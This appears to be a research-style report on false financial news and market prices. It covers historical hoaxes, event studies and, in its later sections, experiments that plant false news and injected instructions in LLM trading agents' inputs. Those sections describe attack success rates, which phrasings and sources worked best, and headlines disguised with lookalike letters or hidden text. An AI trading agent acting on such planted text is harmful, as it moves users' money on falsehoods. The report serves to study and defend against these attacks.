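NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) gives the most quoted number, a swing of $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. But that window starts three minutes before Hammer Capital's post. The account's owner said that trading desks were already sending the headline around at 10:09. If that is true, the rumour started in private messages. Otherwise, part of the rise had some other cause, and people used the headline to explain it afterwards.

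Czopek (2025) concluded in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* that X users had exaggerated a noncommittal answer. Hammer Capital denied making the headline up, and nobody has shown that anyone posted it in order to trade. On that evidence, the headline was not planted. It still helps show how prices respond to false news, because traders who see a headline cannot see the intention behind it. But counting it as manipulation would be a mistake when estimating how often manipulators try to move prices with false news or how much they earn.

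Deliberate fakes also depend on honest errors. Jakob lied to Internet Wire, but the news services that repeated his claims apparently believed them. Bloomberg's journalists in Paris and whoever ran the Litecoin account apparently believed the fakes they repeated, too. Most traders therefore got these stories from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Why some claims moved prices more

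The times in the table run from first publication, except where another starting point appears.

| Case | Channel | Largest move | Time to largest move | Time to denial or correction | Trading halt | Known profit | The author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Press-release wire, then news services | −59% | 16 min after the first news headline | About 16 min after the headline, 59 after the release | Yes, when the exchange learned the truth | Over $241,000 | 44 months in prison |
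| Vinci, 2016 | Email to news agencies | −18% | 8 min | 8 to 10 min | Three automatic halts | None known | Unidentified as of March 2021 |
| Litecoin, 2021 | Press-release wire | +33% | Under an hour | Under an hour | None reported | None known | Unidentified at the time |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Facebook, then Twitter | S&P 500 −0.3% | 4 min after a prominent tweet | About 20 min | None reported | None known | Unidentified at the time |
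| SEC account, 2024 | Hijacked X account | Bitcoin +2.7%, then −5.8% | Under 15 min | 15 min | None reported | Payment to one conspirator | One conspirator: 14 months in prison |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | X, then CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 +7% at most | Under 10 min | About 20 min | None reported | None known | Probably no forger |

The three largest percentage moves followed false claims about a single company or coin. The content of the claims probably mattered more than thin trading, since Emulex was worth about $3.8 billion before the headline and Vinci was one of France's 40 leading listed companies. If a company's profits are fictitious, most of its share value is in doubt, but an index moves much less because it includes many other firms. When a company that makes up 2% of an index loses 18%, the index falls by only 0.36%, which is about the size of the fall after the Pentagon picture.

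The Litecoin release allows a cleaner comparison because its one false claim concerned two assets. Litecoin rose by a third, while Walmart's shares ended less than 1% lower. Walmart accepting Litecoin would have mattered far more to a minor cryptocurrency than to an enormous retailer.

The order changes completely when the moves are measured in dollars. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value, while the market swing on the morning of the tariff headline was about a thousand times as large. A supervisor worried about the whole market should therefore pay more attention to false news about governments and central banks than to forged company announcements, even though company shares fall further in percentage terms.

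How far traders believe a claim also matters, as does how far they expected it. A rough formula for the price change is

change ≈ (p₁ − p₀) × m.

Here m is the percentage difference between the price if the claim is true and the price if it is false, p₀ is the probability traders gave the claim before the news, and p₁ is the probability they give it after reading the news. Suppose real accounting fraud would cut a share price by 40%, and nobody suspects any. If a forged announcement persuades traders that there is a 45% chance of fraud, the price should fall by 18%, as Vinci's did.

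An absurd claim leaves p₁ close to zero, so it barely moves the price, even if it would be serious if true. A very plausible claim may also have little effect if investors already expect the news. The false bitcoin announcement came from the regulator's own account, which is about as credible as a source can be, but bitcoin rose only 2.7% because many investors already expected the approval. If approval was worth 15% to the price and traders had put its chances at 80%, even complete belief would have added only 3%. By contrast, few people can have expected Walmart to adopt Litecoin, but the idea was easy enough to believe once it appeared.

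The 40%, 15% and 80% in these examples are illustrative, since nobody measured what traders believed. The formula leaves out stop-loss orders and market makers withdrawing, both of which can push a price further than anyone's beliefs would justify.

The tariff headline had a large m, and many people found it believable. The tariffs had just wiped out a great deal of market value, and a prominent hedge fund manager had publicly suggested a pause. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, though not for China. Two of these six falsehoods therefore came close to being true within two days, and a fact-checking program that judged only plausibility would have let both through.

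### Why some lasted longer

Journalists contradicted the AP tweet in just over two minutes, but the White House took about 20 minutes to deny the tariff headline. According to WCCB Charlotte, officials at first seemed as confused as everyone else. Only Trump and perhaps a few advisers could know what he was considering.

Companies usually know the truth about themselves, so the delay comes from noticing the hoax and reaching the people spreading it. Vinci's spokesman denied the story five minutes after the email arrived, and Bloomberg began its corrections four minutes later. The SEC knew it hadn't approved any funds, but somebody else controlled the account that investors would check, so it had to use its chairman's account instead.

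Forgers can also fake a denial. At 16:27, after Bloomberg had published its corrections, it received another fake email in Vinci's name, which correctly denounced the first as a hoax. Vinci's official denial appeared on its website only at 17:02, almost an hour after the false headlines. A program that looks for a second source before it trades, as some did in 2013, would need to make sure that the second source is not the same forger.

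Prices did not always return to their earlier level. Emulex closed slightly above its price at the time of the headline, but Vinci ended the day more than 4% down, according to the AMF. Some traders may have still doubted Vinci's accounts, or the shares may have been weak for other reasons. Bitcoin's fall below its starting price is even odder, because the real approval came a day later. Perhaps some traders thought the denial meant that the SEC would refuse, or had bought with borrowed money and had to sell.

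Only Emulex and Vinci are known to have had their trading halted, and the halts worked differently. Nasdaq stopped trading in Emulex because it had learned that the news was false, so buyers and sellers knew this when trading resumed. In Paris, circuit breakers automatically paused trading in Vinci after large price moves, twice as the shares fell and once as they rose, but the shares still lost more than 18%. The AMF later asked the exchange to lower the threshold and set a minimum pause long enough for people to assess what had happened.

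### The hoaxes that moved nothing

All six cases are well known because prices moved, or seemed to, so they are a poor guide to what a typical hoax does. The fake Vinci release of 2014, for example, appears in the AMF's ruling only because a colleague remembered it during the far more damaging hoax of 2016, and the ruling does not mention any effect of the 2014 release on the share price. If the 2016 hoax had failed, few people outside Bloomberg and Vinci would have had reason to know about the earlier one.

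Suppose forgers attempt 100 hoaxes. Ninety have no effect, and the other ten each move a price by 20%. The true average is 2%, but a list compiled from news reports and court cases will consist mostly of the ten that moved prices, so its average will be close to 20%. Nobody knows what share of real hoaxes have no effect. At the time of the Litecoin hoax, GlobeNewswire's owner distributed 200,000 press releases a year. The wire service said it had never before had a fake release from a fraudulent account, but it could count only the fakes that somebody had noticed.

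The same bias affects the times in the table. People call an event a hoax only after somebody has exposed it, and a quick denial makes exposure much more likely. A false report that nobody corrected would look like ordinary news in the price record, and its effect might last for weeks. The six cases may therefore make a typical reaction look larger and shorter than it is.

The six cases also provide little direct evidence about AI agents, because they all happened before Robinhood and other brokers opened their accounts to such agents in 2026. The prices reflect the decisions of people and older programs. To estimate the average effect even on those traders, a researcher has to start with a set of false articles collected without first checking how prices moved.

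## Measuring how much false news moves prices on average

On average, false financial articles move prices much less than the famous hoaxes did. After a set of promotional articles that companies secretly paid for, the share prices of very small companies rose by about 8% over six months and then lost the whole gain, while the prices of large companies did not react. Errors in a machine-readable news feed had a far smaller effect, moving prices by a tiny fraction of a percent for about half a minute. Some effects last longer. United Airlines' shares stayed underpriced for a week after a false bankruptcy report in 2008, even though the report was corrected in less than an hour.

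### Event studies, and why false news suits them

Researchers usually measure the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from what the share did after the news. The remainder is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ).

R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average return beyond that. If α is zero and β is 1.5, a share that rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of 2.5%. Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the effect over a week or a year.

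A single event is weak evidence, because a small company's shares can easily move 3% on a day without any news. Averaging over 100 unrelated events cuts that noise to about 0.3%, which is low enough to detect an effect of 1%.

With genuine news, nobody knows exactly how far the price should have moved. If it seems to move too little, the market may have been slow, or the researcher may have used the wrong model of what the share should earn. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2017) pointed out in *Fake News in Financial Markets* that false news avoids this problem. A false claim contains no information about the company, so in a perfectly efficient market the price should not react at all, whatever model of returns is right. They called their tests "non-event" studies.

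The prediction of zero assumes that checking a claim takes traders almost no time or money. When checking is slow or expensive, traders can reasonably half-believe a lie for a while, so a price reaction doesn't prove that anyone was foolish. A researcher who follows prices for months also needs a benchmark for expected returns, and an error of 0.5% a month in that benchmark grows to about 3% in six months.

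### The paid-for articles on Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha is a website that publishes investment articles by outside contributors, many of whom use pseudonyms. A public relations firm offered to pay Rick Pearson, a regular contributor, to promote its clients' shares without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover, identified other writers who had taken such money and passed their articles to the SEC, which filed lawsuits in 2014 and 2017.

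The resulting sample is small but unusually well identified. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) compares 171 of these articles, written by 20 authors about 47 companies, with other articles published on the same platform at the same time. Because Pearson looked for payments rather than price moves, the sample avoids most of the bias in a list of famous hoaxes, although campaigns that worked may still have been easier to notice.

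Over the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose by more than 50% relative to the comparison articles, and the part of the share's volatility that market movements do not explain rose by roughly 40%. The extra trading was concentrated in companies no larger than those in the smallest tenth of the New York Stock Exchange, and it was stronger where individual investors owned more of the shares. The increase was not statistically significant in the largest companies.

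Prices followed the same pattern. Among the smallest companies, they rose by an average of 8% over six months, lost all of that gain within a year and eventually fell to 2.5% below their starting level. Large companies' prices did not react. For mid-sized companies, the 2017 draft reported an immediate and lasting fall of 4%, perhaps because investors recognised the promotion and valued the company less because of it. This result deserves less weight because the introduction to the 2019 draft no longer mentions it.

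The 8% probably overstates the effect of the articles alone. Small companies also tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the same time, and their insiders positioned themselves to profit, so the price rise reflects a whole campaign. The clearest example is Galena Biopharma, a drug developer. Its shares more than tripled in four months around the end of 2013, while one author published four promotional articles about it, and then plunged when the articles stopped.

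Some of the articles called "fake" may also have contained accurate claims. US law forbids hiding the payment for an article, so a violation doesn't show that the article was false. Kogan and colleagues treat the articles as knowingly false, but a price change in response to an accurate claim was not an error. A slow reversal can also follow ordinary news. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that shocks from ordinary news help predict returns up to 18 months ahead, and that investors overreact to topics that are ambiguous or attract a lot of attention.

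To study more than 47 companies, Kogan and colleagues collected about 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a rival site, Motley Fool. They scored each article for linguistic signs of deception, using software calibrated on the known fakes. They set a strict threshold, which left most articles unclassified, and labelled 2.8% as fake. Price effects in this larger sample followed the same pattern but were much weaker.

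Mislabelling may explain part of the difference. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine articles, they would make up about a third of the articles it flagged as fake and would dilute the measured effect.

Other accounts describe the practical effect as small. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) said that the Seeking Alpha episode had "no measurable impact on investors' portfolios". Researchers at Cornell found signs that company insiders were contributing anonymous articles to the site, but Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha* reported that this barely moved markets. Both accounts are compatible with an 8% rise in very small companies, since a diversified portfolio holds little of their stock, but someone who had put their savings into Galena would have been affected far more.

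### Distrust spread to genuine articles

The investigation also let Kogan and colleagues measure how trading changed once readers knew that some articles were fake. According to the 2019 draft, trading after any article on these platforms fell by 5.2% across firms of all sizes. It also fell on Motley Fool, which the SEC had not investigated. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), reports that volume fell by 23.5% for small firms and that their price volatility fell by 1.3%.

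A general decline in trading on news could have produced the same result. Kogan and colleagues therefore checked reactions to articles in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, and to companies' own filings and press releases, and found no change. This rules out a trend affecting all news, but not one affecting only social media.

Readers had little ability to tell fake articles from genuine ones, so they distrusted both. Comments containing the words "fake" and "fraud" became more common after the revelation, but they were no more likely to appear under fake articles than under genuine ones. A second study of the SEC's crackdown, *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, also found no evidence that commenters could spot fakes, and it found that Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to do so. Machine-learning programs did better. The harm from the fakes therefore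 included genuine information that investors stopped using, which an average of abnormal returns after false articles doesn't measure.

### When fake articles appear, and the Farmland Partners case

In *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (2022), Betty Liu of Indiana University and Austin Moss of the University of Colorado Boulder studied when such articles appear and which companies they concern. They applied the same labelling method to Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018, with a final sample of 125,475.

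The number of fake articles peaked on the day before a company announced its earnings and was back to normal within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked on the day after the announcement and stayed frequent for eight days. Liu and Moss's explanation is that many people are paying attention just before the announcement, but nobody outside the company can check an article against the new figures until they are published.

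Companies that issued more forecasts and wrote more readable annual reports attracted fewer fake articles, and trading and volatility mostly reacted less to those that did appear. Galena's shares, for example, fell 20% when another Seeking Alpha author used the company's own filings to dispute the promotional claims. But software labeled the articles in this study based on their style, and nobody checked the facts in each one, so the results concern articles that read as deceptive.

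University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* summarises the version of the study published in December 2024 and describes the study's most damaging example. In 2018 an author calling himself Rota Fortunae claimed on Seeking Alpha that 310% of the previous year's earnings at Farmland Partners, a property company, could be made up. The shares fell by more than 40% in one day. People behind the article had sold the shares short beforehand. According to Liu and Moss, the company sued and eventually won, but the case took three years, and the author stayed anonymous for almost two of them.

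The Farmland Partners case also shows why the 8% average is a poor guide to what false bad news would do. Most of the articles in the SEC sample were favourable, because companies were paying for them, and an accusation of fraud can cut a price much faster than praise can raise it.

### United Airlines: a week to recover from an error

On 8 September 2008, false bad news reached the market by accident. A Florida newspaper's website had listed an old story about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company among its most viewed articles. The story had no clear date, and a Google News program indexed it. That morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional investors at about 10:53.

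Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the day. The shares stood at $11.85 when the summary went out and began to fall sharply at about 10:57. By 11:00 they had reached $3.00, 76% below the previous close. They had recovered to around $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg carried the airline's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. When trading resumed at 12:30, investors had been able to learn for over an hour that the story was six years old, yet the shares still closed at $10.92, 11.2% below the previous close.

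That last figure doesn't show a lasting effect by itself, since airline shares might have fallen that day anyway. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's price would have been without the false story. Their event study predicts United's return from three benchmarks instead of one: the S&P 500, an index of the world's airlines and the price of oil. It uses data from March 2008 until the day before the shock.

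For the rest of that week, the actual price averaged 19% below the predicted price. It caught up on 16 September, and the gap averaged only 0.3% from then through 24 September.

The delay is hard to explain. The scare doesn't seem to have driven traders away, because the gap between buying and selling prices didn't stay wide and volume wasn't low. Investors don't seem to have lost confidence in news about United either, because its price didn't stay unusually volatile. The investment bank Lehman Brothers was collapsing that week and United depended on some of the same lenders, but adding bank shares to the model made almost no difference. The model explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so unrelated news about the airline could account for some of the delay.

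The share prices of other airlines make pure coincidence less likely. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest, although the story was not about them, and they also took about a week to return to their predicted prices. At the lowest prices, the five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion of market value, of which United accounted for $1.2 billion, so a supervisor who checked only the company named in the false report would have missed most of the loss.

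### Errors in a machine-readable news feed

People did much of the news reading in the studies so far. To isolate the effect of algorithms, a researcher needs cases where a program misreads a story and people do not.

RavenPack supplies such cases. Its software scores every story on the Dow Jones Newswire for sentiment and for relevance to each company mentioned, and delivers the scores to trading firms in about 300 milliseconds. Relevance scores range from 0 to 100. A bank advising on a takeover typically gets about 20, and RavenPack recommends that customers use only relevance scores of 90 or more.

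RavenPack later improved the software and ran the new version over old stories. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) compares the two versions to find stories that the old one had wrongly rated as highly relevant. Because prices might still have reacted to the stories themselves, the paper uses a control group of stories from 2004 to March 2009. RavenPack had scored these with the old version too, but customers could not receive the scores in time to trade on them. Any additional reaction to the same kind of error after April 2009 should come from programs trading on the score.

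The additional reaction was about half a basis point in the first five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a $50 share moved by about an extra quarter of a cent. Prices began to turn back after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read a story and act, and most of the move had disappeared within two minutes. The estimated reversal was slightly larger than the overreaction, but it was not statistically significant.

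The opposite error is firmer evidence that programs were trading on the scores. When the old version missed a relevant story, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points smaller, against an average of about 13%. This difference was absent before April 2009. Traders also relied more on the scores in industries where RavenPack had recently been accurate.

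The published version of *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) adds that the scores had the greatest effect on reactions to press releases, the format that the Emulex, Vinci and Litecoin forgers all used. A 2018 draft attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for a program to interpret.

CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the market is "quite resilient" to such errors. That is fair for the errors they studied, but those stories were true. A careful reader could see that a story hardly concerned the company and trade against the mistake, but might be unable to tell that a press release was forged until someone denied it. The half basis point also covers only one supplier's scores and is an average over thousands of mostly minor stories that nobody had designed to deceive, whereas a manipulator would choose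 a much more damaging claim.

### What carries over to LLM agents

False news should still be a greater danger to small companies when LLM agents trade, because much of the danger comes from market conditions that the agents' orders would also face. Small companies' shares are less liquid, and fewer professionals are ready to trade against a mistaken price. The studies also found the strongest effects where individual investors owned more of the shares, and Robinhood and its rivals now offer agents to individuals.

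The time to reversal is harder to apply to AI agents. It ranged from two minutes for the feed errors to a week for United and up to a year for the paid promotions, depending on how easily other traders could recognise the mistake and whether they acted on it. LLMs could shorten it in some cases. A model that reads the whole story can work out that a bank was only an adviser. It might also have noticed that the old United article gave the share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12.

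But prices recover only if somebody trades against the error. In the RavenPack study, people could do this because they read the stories differently from the software. If many investors consulted similar models, fewer would disagree with a mistaken reading, and prices could take longer to recover. None of these studies can show how much longer, because their data predate LLM agents.

People traded less on Seeking Alpha articles once they knew some were fake. This distrust may not carry over to AI trading agents at all. An agent would keep using the site in the same way unless its owner changed its instructions or gave it a record of past deceptions.

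The size of the price effects also can't be applied directly to AI agents, because the readers in these studies were people or simple scoring systems. Kogan and colleagues found that the paid-for articles had a stronger, more authoritative tone than other articles and attracted more clicks. A person may find that tone persuasive, but a news-reading algorithm would miss most of it. Only experiments on LLMs can establish whether it also works on them.

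## Testing whether planted text changes an AI agent's trades or advice

In simulated trading, a single false news item often changes an LLM trading agent's decisions. Wang and Saxena's agent changed 62% of its decisions when they added false information to its news, but only 14% when they added text that tried to give it new instructions. Another experiment found a smaller effect, and a changed decision did not always lose money. AI advisers may be just as easy to mislead. One false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy on factual questions from 65% to 18%.

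### How the tests work

The tests compare two decisions by the same agent. A researcher first gives the agent a snapshot of the market and some real news, and records its decision, which is the baseline. The researcher then adds a false item to the news, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the agent again several times. The attack success rate is the share of these later runs in which the decision differs from the baseline:

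attack success rate = (number of runs in which π(m, x + f) ≠ π(m, x)) / R.

As before, π is the agent, m is the market data and x is the real news. The false item is f, and R is the number of runs. Suppose an agent holds a drugmaker's shares when it reads only real news. When it also reads a false report that a regulator has rejected the company's main product, it sells in seven of ten runs and holds in the other three, so the attack success rate for that item is 70%.

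One run would not be enough, because language models choose words partly at random and can answer identical input differently. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Wang and Saxena set it to zero for the baseline, which makes the output as repeatable as possible, and to 0.1, still low, for the runs with false items.

Because of this randomness, a test also needs a control without an attack. If an agent changes its decision in 20% of runs without an attack, a 60% success rate overstates the effect of the falsehood. Wang and Saxena therefore ran their agent ten times on each of 15 stocks at the higher temperature, with only the real news. The decision matched the baseline in all 150 runs, so chance explains almost none of their main result.

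They acknowledge that this control leaves open the possibility that any extra paragraph, true or false, could change the model's output. A stronger control would add a true but unimportant item of the same length.

The success rate counts any change in the action or the number of shares, even one that would be useless to a manipulator. In the main experiment, 95% of the changes were to the action, such as from hold to sell. In a second experiment, where each false item pointed clearly towards buying or selling, 87% of the changed decisions matched the intended direction, so the agent was responding to what the items claimed and not just behaving erratically.

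### False information worked better than false instructions

Wang and Saxena compared two kinds of planted text. Information injection puts a false claim, but no instructions, in the news an agent reads. Prompt injection plants new instructions for the agent, such as to disregard its strategy.

The researchers wrote 25 items of false information and 20 items containing instructions. They tested each item on their simple GPT-4o-mini agent ten times for each of 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil. That made 6,750 runs, or about 10,000 with smaller experiments included.

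The instructions changed 14% of decisions. The success of false information depended on its form:

- 79% for a concrete claim about the company
- 65% for a panel of false technical indicators
- 62% for one conclusion attributed to several sources
- 53% for a one-sided selection of evidence
- 51% for a vague claim that opinion about the share had shifted.

The agent's own instructions probably explain the gap. They tell it to treat news as evidence and act on it, so a false report looks like normal input, while an order to abandon its strategy conflicts with its task. Some of the planted instructions also told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Excluding those raises the figure for instructions to 16%, which barely changes the comparison. A firm that tested its agent only for prompt injection could conclude that it was fairly safe and miss the larger danger from false reports.

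The 10,000 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the main experiment covers 15 stocks on a single trading day, and ten runs on the same stock mostly repeat one another. Average success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, so another day or another list of companies could have produced an average well above or below 62%. The finding that false information works better than false instructions is much firmer, because it held for all 15 stocks.

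### Good news worked better than bad news

In their second experiment, Wang and Saxena imitated 22 kinds of event over 990 runs. False claims about regulation or legal matters changed 67% of decisions, and claims about a company's managers, insiders or short sellers changed 64%. Claims about mergers, share buybacks and similar actions changed 58%, claims about earnings and analysts 46%, and vague talk about a share's momentum 26%. These categories are a rough guide, since within the regulatory and legal category, rumours of export controls changed 87% of decisions but a report of an SEC investigation changed 29%.

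When a kind of event had both a good and a bad version, the good version changed more decisions. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. This is probably because the agent started with no shares, so it could buy in response to good news but often had nothing to sell when the news was bad.

These results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that already owns the shares. Wang and Saxena tested that case, but their agent had decided to sell its holdings before it saw anything false. Bad news could not change a decision to sell, so the measured success rate was 0%. Their experiment did not test how an agent that meant to keep its shares would react to a hoax like the ones about Emulex and Vinci.

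Two items of bad news were far more effective than the rest. Both made very serious claims about a senior executive in about 30 words, and both changed the agent's decision in every run on all 15 stocks, including five that it had been about to buy. With only 15 stocks, the true rate of changed decisions could be as low as 78%.

### Signs of credibility, and what the agent was about to do

Wang and Saxena then reworded some of their most effective items while keeping the claim the same. In one case, removing either the mention of a source or the urgent wording cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. A warning that the reports were unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. The versions with a 0% success rate still added a paragraph making the same claim, so they are the best available evidence against the concern that any added text would change the model's output.

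The size of this effect is uncertain because the study tried each item on only one stock, with five runs per version. The study also cites an experiment on AI forecasters in which the named publisher made no difference, so models may give more weight to a source in some tasks than in others.

The false tweet of 2013 came from the Associated Press's real account, but Wang and Saxena's agent responded to the mere mention of a source, which anyone can type.

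The effect of false indicators also varied with what the agent would have done without them. They changed 91% of decisions on stocks it would have held, but 12% on stocks it would have bought. In the second group, real indicators in the same input already supported buying. Concrete claims about the company changed 69% of decisions in the first group and 100% in the second. The groups contain different companies, ten in one and five in the other, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

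In a small test on five stocks, telling the agent to trade conservatively instead of aggressively cut the attack's average success rate from 70% to 28%. The rate fell to zero on the three stocks where the agent would otherwise have held, but stayed at 70% on the two it was about to buy. A firm that tests its own agent only on days when it would hold could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

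Items that named the wrong company changed only 7% of the agent's decisions. Adding other news did not weaken the effect of a strong false claim, though. When Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the feed for three stocks, the false item still succeeded in all 60 runs.

None of those extra headlines contradicted the false claim. In the real hoaxes, prices usually recovered after a denial, so an agent's response to a denial may matter more than any of these results. Wang and Saxena leave testing that response to future work.

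### Why one model looked immune

In most of these experiments, the false item came at the end of the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena expected the label to make their figures conservative, since a careful model might discount labelled text. To check, they tested 12 items on four models from three companies, both with the label and as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. Each figure in the table comes from 108 runs on three stocks.

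| Model | Developer | Decisions changed, with label | Decisions changed, blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the claims were labelled, but the same claims changed nearly half of its decisions when the label was removed. The labelled test measured whether the model would heed a warning, which a manipulator wouldn't supply. Anyone choosing a model from the labelled results would have picked Claude as the safe option. The unlabelled claims also appeared at the beginning of the news instead of the end, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

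The 46% to 72% range probably overstates the effect of a typical false item, because Wang and Saxena chose these 12 for having worked best on GPT-4o-mini. But the items also worked on models from other companies, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models.

### Why GPT-5 did no better overall

In a test with five labelled items and five stocks, false information changed 45% of the decisions made by GPT-5, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. It changed 44% of decisions for the older GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

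The two models had similar averages, but each was more vulnerable than the other to some kinds of planted text. The claims about executives changed 43% of GPT-5's decisions and 93% of GPT-4o's. False indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions, and one conclusion attributed to several sources changed 40%, but neither changed any of GPT-4o's.

Wang and Saxena argue that a more capable model can detect contradictions within its input, but that it would need an outside source to expose an invented fact about a company, because such a fact contradicts nothing in the input. This explains GPT-4o's results well but GPT-5's badly. GPT-5's input included real indicators that conflicted with the false ones, and it often acted on the false ones anyway.

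The 60% also comes from only 15 runs, and the 150-run control used GPT-4o-mini, so the control doesn't show how often GPT-5's decisions change by chance.

The newest models in these trading experiments are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose mostly fast, cheap models because an investor who runs an agent on many shares every day would probably do the same. The GPT-5 result gives little reason to assume that a newer model will resist false news, but it is too limited to predict how often it will. A broker or investor would have to repeat the test on that model to find out.

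### Changed decisions did not always lose money

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of agent, which remembered past news and trades. It traded Bitcoin in a simulation of 60 days in March and April 2023. Each day the researchers' system made small changes to real news stories, using the agent's earlier reactions to choose changes that were more likely to work.

The altered news changed the agent's decision on 16 of 60 days (27%). The system also rewrote part of the agent's instructions, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without that step, the altered news changed the decision on 14 days (23%). These rates are hard to compare with the 62% from Wang and Saxena, because their items made blunter claims and their agent had no memory.

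The changed decisions cost the Bitcoin agent very little. It gained 23.5% with real news and 22.3% with altered news. Three other methods of producing false news changed fewer decisions, and with them the agent gained between 40% and 53%, more than with real news. If an agent's original plan was not especially good, a false story can push it into a better trade by luck.

Wang and Saxena found much the same in a simulation on six stocks. A single false news item left a $10,000 account slightly better off on average, whether the news was good or bad. When they repeated the false news every day for two months, bad news cost the accounts an average of $309. Good news left them $1,309 better off, largely because one company's shares did very well. The attack success rate measures loss of control over the agent, but whether that loses money depends on how the market moves afterwards.

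Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found a clearer cost. They gave agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 large technology and other Nasdaq stocks in a simulation of one October. One agent, which chose its own tools and actions, gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with false news. False news cut its return to less than half of what it earned with real news, and to less than it earned with no news.

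A second agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. With false news, it gained 5.8% and its account never fell more than 1% below its peak, while the flexible agent's account fell almost 5% below its own peak. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed stages partly protected the second agent.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the fake-news results include no run of the fixed-stage agent with real news. In the paper's other experiments, the same type of agent gained only about 1% without interference, so the false news may have raised its return. It also kept most of its money in cash, investing 27% on average against 69% for the flexible agent, so any mistake would have hurt it less. The simulation covered a single month and ignored trading fees.

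### Headlines that look normal to people

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied changes to headlines that a person would not see, unlike the false items in the earlier experiments, which a careful reader could doubt. In some headlines they replaced letters in the company's name with near-identical characters from another alphabet, so that a program might not recognise the company. In others they hid extra words in the web page's code, so that the words reached the model with the rest of the headline but did not appear on screen. A manipulator would need control of the headline, perhaps as a dishonest editor or by breaking into a news feed.

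The trading system combined a forecast from past prices with a language model's score of news sentiment. It traded ten large US stocks with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025, and gained 19.2% with unaltered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues then altered the headlines about one company on one day and reran all 14 months. They repeated this for every company and every day with news, for a total of roughly 8,000 simulated attacks.

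The worst attack altered headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. It lowered the return by 17.7 percentage points, which would have cut the gain from 19.2% to about 1.5%. That is the difference over the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes it as a loss of annual return. The average loss was 3.7 points for the lookalike letters and 3.2 for the hidden words. Some attacks raised the return, in one case by 4.6 points.

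One day can matter this much because each trade changes how much money is available for later ones. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because any accidental change to one day's trade might have changed the trades that followed, and the undisturbed run may have been a lucky one. A useful control would have changed single decisions at random and measured how much the final return changed.

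Rizvani and colleagues compared ten models on headlines with lookalike letters in the company's name. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still matched 88% of the headlines to the right company, while GPT-5 matched 50% and FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, matched less than 1%. The attacks changed the system's final return by an average of 0.5 points with o3 and 4.5 points with FinBERT. Reasoning seems to have helped o3, but o3 Pro, a version meant to be more capable, did much worse, so reasoning was not a reliable defence.

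Even a Robinhood customer who opened the original article before approving an agent's trade would see a perfectly normal headline.

Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who worked in financial technology, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic. About 70% said their industry used AI at least fairly commonly to score news or make trading decisions from it, but only nine of the 27 said they used AI to score news sentiment themselves or planned to.

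The researchers chose which 83 people to approach, and about a third replied, so the sample may not represent the industry. But the replies fit the Financial Markets Standards Board's account, in which AI mostly supplies inputs to conventional trading programs.

### Prices in the tests did not react

All of these trading experiments used past prices, which could not respond to the false news. The tests could understate the danger, because a price move in a live market might seem to confirm the story. They could also overstate it, because an agent that checks the news again might find a denial and reverse its trade.

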